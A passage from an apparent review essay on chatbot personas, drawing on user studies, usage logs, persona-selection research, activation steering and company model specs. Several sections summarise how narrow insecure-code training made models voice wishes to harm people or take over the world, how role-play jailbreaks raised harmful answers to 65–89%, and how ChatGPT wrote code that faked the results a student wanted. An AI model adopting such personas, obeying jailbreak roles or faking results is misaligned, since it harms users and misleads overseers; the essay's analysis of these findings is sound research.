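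This partly supports the argument for retirement, which depends on the persona's benefit falling while its costs stay high. But the benefit that fell was pleasure, not help with using the system. Attachment is a cost only if it leads to harm, such as misplaced trust or less time with other people, so someone who is a little sad to lose a chatbot has not necessarily been harmed.

Studies of a few weeks also can't show what happens over years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether. The true share could be higher or lower, because nearly two-thirds did not reply, and people who had lost interest in chatbots may also have had little interest in the survey.

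People's sadness about losing a chatbot may not reliably predict how they would fare without it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day and spent more time with people, partly because they asked other people for help. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and they gave up the whole assistant, not only its persona. An assistant without a persona would still answer questions, so it might keep people from asking one another for help just as much as an assistant with one.

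## Whether users come to understand language models better

The case for retiring the persona depends on people learning what a chatbot is as they use it. Someone who understands chatbots better should be able to predict when they will be wrong, be less likely to attribute qualities to them that they lack, and get more useful work out of them. A user can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. For example, a solicitor might learn to get excellent drafts from a chatbot and still assume that the cases it cites exist, and a teenager might know which homework questions a chatbot gets wrong and still believe that it likes her.

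### What people compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and give a reason. They surveyed a different group of about 1,000 people each month from May 2023 to August 2024, except for four months missed because of technical problems, and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers. Respondents most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), or a search engine (9%).

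To measure how humanlike each metaphor was, the researchers had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counted as humanlike. Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors grew by 34%, and the metaphors became 41% warmer. People increasingly compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers, search engines and mirrors. These trends should have gone the other way if exposure to AI taught the public to see it as a machine.

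However, a humanlike metaphor can reflect an accurate understanding of AI. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time, because he has a lot to say but doesn't understand the context. That person would probably check a chatbot's answers more carefully than someone who compared it to a professor because it "always has the answer".

The metaphors also implied 8% less competence by the end. Cheng and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which people preferred AI when its description made it sound less competent. Alternatively, more people may have run into AI's mistakes, in which case the public could have become better at expecting errors even as it described AI in more human terms.

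The survey questioned different people each month, so it can't show whether any individual's view changed. The monthly samples matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, so shifts in these can't explain the trend. But respondents in 2024 may have been more likely than those in 2023 to have used a chatbot, for example to draft emails, rather than knowing AI mainly from films and the news. "Assistant" reasonably describes what the product does for people who use it that way.

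### Consciousness, intelligence and advice

Beliefs about consciousness seem to have moved in the opposite direction over nearly the same period. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. About 43% chose 1, meaning it clearly had none, compared with 33% in a survey 13 months earlier.

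Participants in the later study also completed a task in which ChatGPT appeared to give them advice, which could have affected their answers. But those who did the task before rating consciousness gave slightly higher ratings than those who did it afterwards, so the task probably doesn't explain the drop.

More people were comparing AI to a friend or teacher, while fewer thought it might be conscious. We would expect this if the comparison were becoming a dead metaphor. However, two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and people who deny that a chatbot is conscious may still respond to it socially.

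*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a US survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which people who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them. Using a chatbot may make it seem more conscious, or people who already find chatbots lifelike may use them more. Neither explanation fits the idea that ordinary use reliably corrects the belief that chatbots are conscious.

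Correcting users' misunderstandings of chatbots might not make them more careful with a chatbot's advice. In Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's task, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer they thought was ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. The answers they saw came from earlier participants and were right about 62% of the time, no better than the participants' own first choices. When that answer differed from their own, participants switched 58% of the time, and they ended up no more accurate than before.

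Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it had more capacity for feelings took it slightly less often. The study measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so they may not have caused the behaviour. Still, the results suggest that a user could stop believing a chatbot has feelings and go on trusting it too much, because trust depends more on how intelligent it seems.

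### How Copilot users changed

Surveys of beliefs can't show whether people become more skilled. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked for signs of skill in the conversations of 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of the remaining users were probably new to the product. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations per day to track overall changes in use.

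One of their measures was the complexity of users' messages, estimated from sentence length. Individual users' sentences grew 6 to 10% longer from the first quarter of their active days on Copilot to the last. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large. The table gives these changes as numbers of words, assuming sentences averaged ten words at the start.

| Comparison | Approximate increase | Average sentence at the end |
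|---|---|---|
| The same users, early and late in their own use | 6–10% | 10.6–11 words |
| All users, early and late in the study | 18–30% | 11.8–13 words |

If the users had stayed the same, average sentence length could have grown only as much as those users' own sentences did. Individual learning therefore accounts for at most about a third of the increase. The rest came from a change in who was using Copilot.

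Hicke and Tomlinson checked this by looking at people who used Copilot on only one to four days and so had little time to learn. Those who started later in the study already wrote in the way that was becoming typical of users overall. A company that looked only at its overall figures could easily mistake the arrival of different customers for learning among existing ones.

The newcomers may have learned about language models elsewhere. Someone who first opened Copilot in September 2024 could already have used ChatGPT for a year or picked up advice from friends. If so, they would need a temporary aid less, but Copilot's records can't show what they already knew.

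Heavy users differed from light users about ten times as much as individual users changed over time. Heavy users wrote more complex messages, asked for more professional and creative work, and completed more of their tasks. But people who became heavy users were already different in their early conversations, so comparing beginners with veterans on a single day would make much of this difference look like the effect of practice.

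The one noticeable change in individual users was a drop of roughly 10 to 30% in the number of different purposes and subjects they brought to Copilot, as they settled on the uses they preferred. They may have learned what Copilot was good for, or they may have stopped looking for other uses.

These measures are only loosely related to understanding. A longer sentence may contain useful detail or just more words. Task completion rose by at most 2% for individuals, but an AI model judged this, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 62% of the conversations. The model often marked conversations as incomplete because they contained no definite task, as when someone typed only "Hi". Averages could also hide opposite changes in different users. A user who had learned to distrust Copilot's answers might keep typing the same questions.

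### The first five conversations

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that people very quickly form habits in how they word their requests. They studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a free service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. For each conversation, they separated the task from the wording. In "Please write a Python program", for example, writing the program is the task and "please" is part of the wording.

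Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of task, about two for every three conversations, but they settled on two to four kinds of wording within about five conversations. Wording did not become more alike from one user to another, though we would expect it to if experience taught everyone the same effective way to write a request.

People who treated the chatbot as a conversational partner early on also tended to keep doing so. Those who said "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For "you", the figures were 26% and 4.3%.

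Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the influence of early experience, but a polite person would say "please" early and late regardless of how the first conversations went. Their statistical model allows for some users being more polite in general, but it can't fully separate a habit formed in the first five conversations from one the user already had, because both stay constant for each user. To separate them, researchers would have to randomly assign new users to different kinds of first conversation. Such an experiment could also show whether a humanlike greeting creates habits that outlast it.

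Users' wording can still change after it has settled. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording differed from their recent pattern by about as much as a beginner's varies. These users had chosen to try the new model and may have been unusually curious. But if people explore again whenever they notice a new model, even users with years of experience may repeatedly return to varying their wording somewhat as beginners do.

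Zhu and colleagues suggest that people stop exploring because chatbots are forgiving. A search engine that misinterprets a query returns useless links, and a program with a bug may not run. A chatbot gives a plausible reply to almost any request, so a user who gets a mediocre answer may never find out that a different question would have worked better.

The service's users were not typical, however. Hicke and Tomlinson studied a larger set of conversations from the same service and found that its users most closely resembled Copilot's heaviest users. They also warn that researchers can identify these users only by their internet addresses, which several people may share. Still, they found persistent habits among Copilot users too, whom Microsoft could identify more reliably.

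### Expecting errors and catching them

Heavy users learn that chatbots make mistakes. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, all but one of whom used language models. Thirty-five described the risk of made-up answers, 31 checked answers against other sources, and 22 had stopped using the models for at least one kind of task.

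One doctoral student had relied on ChatGPT to write statistical code for so long that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. Then a graph stayed the same whatever data the student put in, because ChatGPT had written a function that generated the results the student wanted to see. After this and another failure, the student went back to reference sites and used the model only as a last resort.

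The argument for retiring personas depends on this kind of learning, but it took a serious failure to produce it, and the student discovered the problem only because the graph was visibly wrong. Another student noticed that a model's advice to sterilise live frogs with ethanol would have killed them, probably thanks more to knowing about frogs than to knowing about language models.

The interviews are also evidence against the idea that users gradually improve a single mental model. Viana and colleagues found that 28 of the students sometimes viewed the language model as a tool, 25 sometimes viewed it as humanlike, and 20 switched between the two. One student called it "just a mathematical framework" and said it could not be trusted, but also thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. "I do know that it's a robot," the student said. "But I still feel like I have to respect it."

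Viana and colleagues argue that people deliberately switch between these views because each helps with a different problem. Thinking of the model as a calculator helped one student defend using it in academic work, while thinking of it as a person can make its mistakes easier to forgive. They warn that designs that allow only one view could make the technology's flaws harder to tolerate.

If they are right, removing the persona could take away something that experienced users still use. But the student who felt obliged to be respectful does not sound entirely in control of the feeling, which fits CASA's account of automatic social responses at least as well. Because the researchers interviewed each student only once, they can't tell whether switching becomes less common with experience. A scale from "tool" to "friend", like the one Kirk and colleagues used, would miss the switching because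 people can choose only one position on it.

People who see a chatbot as a machine can still miss its mistakes. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot in a web browser. The students had used other chatbots or voice assistants. Most pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results, which was close to how it worked.

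They also knew that chatbots invent things and said they would check anything important. But when Copilot listed its sources, most felt reassured without opening them. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a source reliable because it appeared to come from Britain's National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe "Sage & Thyme", a course on talking to people in distress.

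Experience had not taught the students a shared way of asking questions either. Some gave as much detail as possible, while others kept requests short because they thought Copilot would miss details in long ones. When Copilot failed, they often blamed their own wording, as the least technical Siri users had done ten years earlier. Users who blame themselves for a system's mistakes are unlikely to learn much about its limits.

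A mistake can also make a chatbot seem more like a person. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), a qualitative study of nonsensical answers, people stopped seeing ChatGPT as soothing and polite and instead saw it as either an unfamiliar "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile to humanity. People who take a strange answer as a sign of hostility have noticed the error but misunderstood its cause. Errors can improve someone's mental model only if the person has some idea of what could have caused them.

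### When a better explanation doesn't help

If people don't learn enough from use, makers could explain the system to them. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how a language model produces suggestions and how the text already on the page affects them.

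Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they asked for help, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the letter. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

People who had watched the longer video understood the system better, according to a short quiz, and found it easier to use. The two groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, although the researchers had expected the better-informed group to steer the system more deliberately and write better letters. That group accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. The two groups' letters did not differ significantly in relevance, flow or tone.

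Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. This is plausible because someone who knows where a suggestion comes from may feel less need to check it. But there are other possible explanations. Two-thirds of the people who watched the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the longer one. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but 48 people are too few to rule it out. The longer video may also have tired people.

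An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result: 11% of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group contained errors, compared with 22% for the other group. This reversal is a reason to wait for a larger experiment before concluding that explanations do harm.

The experiment weakens the assumption that people who understand language models better will always use them better. A careful reader can spot a grammar mistake, and knowing how a model generates text doesn't help much in finding it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, a video that described language models as machines seemed to make people more alert to contradictions. An explanation may help most when it includes which mistakes to look for. The writing assistant also had little persona to begin with, so a plain interface evidently doesn't make people careful by itself.

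### The models changed too

Chatbots changed while people were getting used to them, which complicates all of the evidence about change over time. Newer models are more capable, and Kirk and colleagues found that they had also become warmer and more personal. People described AI in more humanlike terms in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps because they understood it less well, or because they correctly noticed that it talked more like a person.

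New models can make both learning and habituation hard to detect. If a year of experience lowers someone's rating of a chatbot's humanness by one point and a new model raises it by one point, the rating stays the same, and a researcher may conclude that the person learned nothing.

Users' predictions of chatbot errors have a similar problem, because they can become outdated as models change, even if users keep learning. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots were bad at arithmetic was right at the time, but their view is outdated if they still avoid using one for calculations in 2026.

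Following the same users for longer doesn't solve this. For every user,

*today's date = the date they started + how long they have been using chatbots.*

When a company updates a model for everyone, a researcher following one group of users sees the model change as the users gain experience. Comparing new and experienced users on the same day keeps the model the same, but the experienced users chose to start earlier and may always have been different, as Copilot's heavy users were. Comparing people who started in different years at the same level of experience means that both the model and the people differ.

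Researchers could separate these influences by recruiting people who had hardly used chatbots and randomly assigning half to start immediately and half to start six months later. Everyone would use the same version of an openly available model, which no company could update during the study. The researchers would test both groups on the same day, just before the second group started. Because the assignment was random, any reliable difference between the groups would come from using the chatbot.

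The tests would measure each kind of improvement separately:

- **Predicting errors:** participants would see 50 requests and bet on which ones the model would answer correctly.
- **False attributions:** they would say what they thought the model could know or feel, and the researchers would observe how they treated it.
- **Skill:** they would complete a set of practical tasks, and graders who didn't know which group they belonged to would mark the results.

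If the experienced group predicted 40 of the 50 results correctly and the waiting group only 30, people would have learned something about the model's errors from six months of use. The researchers could then repeat the test with a newly released model. If the experienced group lost its advantage, its knowledge would have applied only to the old model. The researchers could also add a group whose model received regular updates, to see whether people keep up with the changes.

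To test the persona's effect, the researchers could randomly give half of each group a version without humanlike language. If the persona helps people form a usable mental model, users who have the persona should learn faster at first. If it misleads them, they should be slower to predict errors or more likely to think the model has feelings, even after months of practice.

The researchers would also need to test people who stopped using the chatbot. These people may have understood it least, or they may have understood it well enough to decide they didn't need it. The waiting group would be harder to manage, because its members would have to avoid chatbots for six months, and search engines, phones and office software now include them. A shorter wait would be easier to enforce, but it would leave less time for users' understanding to develop.

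## How training gives a model its persona

Even if every user understood chatbots perfectly, a maker could retire the persona without loss only if removing it left the rest of the model intact. That would be easy if the persona were like the leather texture on Apple's calendar app. How similar the two are depends on how a model acquires its persona.

### From prediction to an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in a document, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a news story, a computer program or an argument on a web forum.

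To continue a text about people, a language model has to represent what they know and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by a version of Claude that had been pretrained but not trained further. Linda hopes her former colleague David will recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. The ending makes sense only if the model kept track of his ambition and her ignorance of it.

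At this stage the model has no persona of its own. If the text begins "My job is to", the model might continue as a nurse, a priest or a salesman. Developers can make it respond as an assistant by writing the input as a transcript, with a user's question followed by a label for the assistant's turn. The model then predicts what the assistant would write. In 2021 Askell and her colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the model would continue in the same way.

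Post-training makes this character the default, so nobody has to supply sample conversations to get the assistant. In supervised learning, the developer trains the model to reproduce good sample answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

The transcript also helps explain why the model says "I". Askell told Hill that this is just how anything that speaks refers to itself, but developers chose to present the task as a conversation. A pre-trained model can just as well continue an encyclopaedia entry or a table, neither of which has a speaker.

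Murray Shanahan and two colleagues gave an early account of this arrangement in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They called the model and the software that generates text from it the simulator, and the characters it can produce simulacra. They argued that users could coax a chatbot into threats or abuse because the model had learned from human behaviour of every kind and could play disagreeable characters too. In their view, there was no true self behind the assistant, and "it is role-play all the way down". On this account, removing the assistant character would leave a model that could still play other characters, not a neutral tool.

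In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) objects that role play normally presupposes an agent playing the role. He also thinks users can't easily keep treating a chatbot as fiction when its makers have designed it to invite sincere anthropomorphism. This second point is a reason to doubt that the persona will become a dead metaphor. Neither point settles what happens to the rest of a model's behaviour when a developer changes part of its character.

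### Training one behaviour and changing others

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a model can already simulate. This implies that training a model to give a certain answer will make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

Several experiments fit the idea that a model takes on the persona its training data suggests. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then wrote that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. In another experiment, training on archaic names for birds led a model to write that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s, and a person who uses those names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

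The most persuasive evidence comes from a variation on the first experiment. Researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code, and the model did not become broadly malicious. The code by itself therefore can't have caused the malice. The results differed because writing insecure code implies something different about the writer when the user has asked for it.

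Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious in this way. They found a pattern that was stronger in these versions and that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it. The later training seems to have amplified a type of character that the model had already learned from the text it was first trained on.

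Researchers can measure some traits directly with persona vectors, which Anthropic describes as patterns of activity in a model's neural network that control its character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, explains how to find one. Researchers start from an ordinary description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and compare the model's internal activity in two groups of answers:

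*persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it*

According to Marks and colleagues, 2025 research on persona vectors found vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both written instructions and further training could shift a model along these vectors. Adding a vector strengthens its trait and subtracting it weakens it, as with the steering vector Kirk and colleagues used.

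If traits have separate vectors, a developer might be able to reduce a model's warmth without changing its judgement. But traits with separate names can still change together. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, the warmest setting was also by far the most sycophantic.

Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells a chatbot with a carefully designed character. They say they are unsure how complete their theory is, and concede that current methods may be best at finding the patterns a model has kept from pre-training, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is. Chatbots also make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the model simulating the character. That is plausible, but being able to explain away unhumanlike behaviour in this way makes their theory harder to refute.

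### The assistant among 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where the default assistant sits among other characters. They instructed three openly available models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They then averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed.

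In all three models, the roles differed most along a range from colourful or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the assistant's average activity minus the average for all the roles, then pushed models along it in both directions.

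When researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the assistant persona, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushed further, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to a god of code. The invented identities varied by model, and Gemma was more likely to invent a nonhuman identity than a human one.

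This complicates the idea that a well-behaved model has to be humanlike. At the assistant end of the axis, the models described themselves as AI, and Qwen and Llama claimed to have human lives more often as they moved away from it. In Qwen, the traits at the assistant end included "transparent" and "grounded", while "dramatic" and "enigmatic" were at the other end, so a model could be strongly in character as the assistant and still be rather dry.

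However, the assistant persona appears to have human origins. Lu and colleagues added the same direction to versions of Gemma and Llama that had not been post-trained, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, appeared more often in the completions, and religious purposes less often. They conclude that the assistant persona draws mainly on helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

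A model can become more likely to give harmful answers when it leaves the assistant character. Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks (instructions meant to get round a model's safeguards) that told models to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when asked the same kinds of question without a role. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made harmful answers significantly less common, usually because the model redirected the conversation to something harmless.

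Distance from the assistant only partly explains harmful answers. In a separate test, a model's position on the axis in one reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers in the next, accounting for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Models also left the assistant's range without a jailbreak. In conversations with simulated users, they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their nature. Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift". The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall, so models may be reacting to each message more than drifting gradually.

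To hold the character steady, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis. Whenever the model's activity fell below the minimum, they moved it back up:

*new activity = old activity + (minimum − current position) × axis direction*

If the minimum is 5 and the model's current position is 3, the method pushes the model two units towards the assistant. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this method cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

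These experiments show that a stable default character protects users, and that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to it. They can't show which parts of the character protect users, because the axis combines tone, self-description and good behaviour, and moving a model along it changes all of them at once. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when a developer removes only the pleasantries.

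### Askell's case for a humanlike character

Askell told Hill that models have a better grasp of being human than of being a tool or an AI, because they learn from writing by and about people. In *A New Kind of Entity*, an interview with Eric Newcomer, she added that the training data describes people and the robots of science fiction, but hardly ever the kind of entity a model actually is.

Fictional robots can be a worse basis for a persona than people. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about its "secret goal", and it completed the thought with "making paperclips". Paperclip-making is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this answer. Training a model to take on a machine persona may therefore also give it traits of fictional machines.

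But developers can change a model's training data. Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training data produced a better-behaved assistant, and that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI had the opposite effect. Someone could also write descriptions of honest, impersonal systems to add to the data. Newer models also learn from text about earlier chatbots, so the shortage that Askell describes should ease with time, although those chatbots mostly called themselves "I".

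Askell's best-known argument is that tools don't object. "Your spanner's never like, 'This shouldn't be built,'" she told Hill. Some tools do object in a sense, even without a personality, as when many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes. But their designers had to foresee that use, and Askell is concerned with situations that nobody has foreseen.

Askell said in the Newcomer interview that complete deference to users or to the company deploying the model, which some people consider the safest design, is also a persona. She would worry about a person who did whatever anyone asked without thinking, and she fears that a model with this character might behave badly in new situations. The insecure-code experiments make that fear reasonable because narrow training had wide effects, but they don't show that training for deference would have bad effects.

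Askell's remaining argument is that users can see from a visible character that they are not consulting an infallible oracle. The evidence for this is poor. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, humanlike cues did not make a chatbot seem significantly less competent, and in research that Hill cites, people were more inclined to believe humanlike systems. A chatbot can also say that it might be wrong without having personal tastes.

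### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic has published a "constitution" that describes the character it wants Claude to have. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Askell explains how the company trains Claude on the document, which is more than 20,000 words long. Claude writes conversations where the constitution might apply, reads the whole document, and works out how it should respond. During reinforcement learning, a model compares possible answers and judges which fits the constitution better. Askell thinks using one document helps keep the character coherent, because separate teams might otherwise give the model different values in different areas.

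In its announcement, Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand the reasons for its values to apply them in new situations, though the company keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Askell makes nearly the same argument, but she is the constitution's main author, so her agreement isn't independent support. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so it evidently doesn't think every useful model needs exactly this character.

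OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" but also calls for it to be warm, curious and playful (OpenAI, 2025).

| | Claude's constitution | Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model is | A new kind of entity, which might be conscious | A tool that empowers its users |
| How it handles hard cases | Judgement, with a few absolute limits | A ranking of whose instructions count most, with fixed safety rules |
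| Its manner | Like a brilliant friend with expert knowledge | Like a colleague, not a close friend |
| Its feelings | Anthropic is uncertain whether it has any | It should neither pretend to have them nor bluntly deny them |

OpenAI's example for the last row is a user who feels sad and asks how the assistant is. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant claims to feel down too. It also rejects one in which the assistant says it is a language model without feelings, which OpenAI considers unnatural and unempathetic. In the reply it approves, the assistant says it is "chugging along as always". Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI writes that the assistant "genuinely enjoys" getting closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with its rule against pretended feelings.

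Shneiderman's reworded refusal would have broken OpenAI's October 2025 rules, which told models not to mention in a refusal that OpenAI had trained them and to avoid reminding users that they are AI. At least some of the humanlike language is therefore a company's choice rather than an unavoidable result of learning from human text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* similarly acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Other humanlike behaviour seems unintended, as when a Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

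The Model Spec also separates manner from safety more sharply than Askell does. Warmth is a guideline that a user can override just by writing in a different style, but no user or developer can override the most serious safety rules. So OpenAI, at least, intends users to be able to turn off the warmth without changing what the model refuses, though it admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. But OpenAI expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on "broader skills and dispositions", such as respecting the limits of a task. On this point the two companies are closer than their descriptions of the model as a tool or an entity suggest.

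### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, wants to avoid giving AI an agent's character. He told Hill that he had received messages from ChatGPT users who were convinced their chatbot was conscious, and he expects such beliefs to harm society. He worries more that AI systems with their own goals could escape human control.

In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world instead of imitating or pleasing people. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

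The proposal includes an answer to Askell's spanner. A Scientist AI could estimate the probability that another system's planned action would cause serious harm, and software could block the action if that probability was too high. People would have to decide in advance what counts as serious harm and how much risk to accept, whereas Askell wants the model to supply some of that judgement.

Scientist AI challenges the assumption that useful AI must start from a humanlike assistant. But because it would be trained differently, even if it works, it won't show that developers could remove the character from ChatGPT or Claude and keep everything else.

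### Which layers training needs

Training requires little from the presentation layer beyond a label to mark whose turn it is, so a company can show users any name, face or window. However, a model can learn to associate a name with particular behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German answers, and it responded in German when told to act as Pangolin. Askell points out that each new Claude also learns about its predecessors. Hiding the name from users would not change these associations, but training a model under a new name might.

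Most of the language layer also looks optional, but developers need to be careful about how they replace the old wording. Marks and colleagues warn that a model trained to deny having emotions may come to represent the assistant as a character who has them and is lying. The lying could then spread to other subjects, as malice did in the insecure-code experiments. This warning is based on their theory, not on an experimental result. It also doesn't apply to every impersonal sentence. Shneiderman's refusal accurately describes what OpenAI designed the model to do, so it should not lead a model to associate the assistant with a liar. Marks and colleagues list, as one option, a stock answer stating that the question of whether the model has emotions is unsettled and that its developer trained it to give this response.

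Dispositions are different, because any model that answers requests will have some pattern in what it accepts and refuses. Anthropic first used "character training" on Claude with Claude 3, and hoped that traits such as careful thinking might make the model more discerning about harmful tasks. Careful thinking doesn't obviously require small talk, since a surgeon who is curt with patients can still refuse to perform an unnecessary operation.

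A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same decisions about what to refuse, with one speaking as a humanlike assistant and the other describing itself as software. Researchers would then give both copies harmful requests unlike any in the training. If the impersonal copy refused as many of these as the humanlike one and was no less helpful with ordinary requests, the judgement Askell wants to protect would not depend on the humanlike manner Shneiderman wants to remove.

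## What changes when humanlike language is removed

Researchers can learn what users gain or lose without humanlike language by rewording a chatbot's answers and measuring how people's preferences and the answers' accuracy change. They have tested some changes this way, but many others are only proposals.

### Twenty-eight edits

*Dehumanizing Machines* lists 28 kinds of edit that might make a chatbot's text less humanlike. Thirteen came from earlier papers, and the other 15 came from 350 Americans who read short chatbot answers, marked whatever seemed humanlike and rewrote it. The table shows a selection.

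| Edit | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "I" | "I am Claude" | "This is an AI language model" | Earlier papers |
| Remove personal opinions | "My favorite movie is" | "An iconic movie is" | Earlier papers |
| State the system's limits | "I voted for" | "AI systems cannot vote" | Earlier papers |
| Sound more mechanical | "I'm ready!" | "Prepared for input." | Earlier papers |
| Drop the "we" that includes the system | "we" | "people" | Participants |
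| Remove care for the user | "I hope you have a great time" | Deleted | Participants |
| Remove advice | "You should avoid eating ice cream" | Deleted | Participants |

Some researchers recommend that chatbots address the user as "you", while others would remove the word along with greetings and other chatty phrases, as many of the participants did.

Eleven of the earlier papers proposed edits to a system's output, but only five tested whether the edits reduced anthropomorphism. *Dehumanizing Machines* doesn't test its list of edits on other readers, so it doesn't show whether they would find the rewritten answers less humanlike or trust them less.

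Some edits clearly fail to remove humanlike language. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been "a young teenager" from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI", which still implies that it had a youth. Participants also deleted "maybe" from factual statements but added "may be" to advice, both times to make the text sound more objective. Deleting "maybe" is risky if the system is likely to be wrong.

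Two comments suggest how humanlike wording could become a dead metaphor. One participant marked "Great!" as humanlike but added that it didn't seem very humanlike because so many AI systems open with a stock phrase. Another called "I" inherently human, "though it could be different someday".

### A score for humanlike tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measure humanlike tone with a single score, HumT. The idea resembles the test of whether "he" or "she" fits a metaphor for AI better than "it". A small language model, GPT-2, estimates how probable a text is when a person says it and when "it" does:

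*HumT = log [(P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) ÷ P("It said" + text)]*

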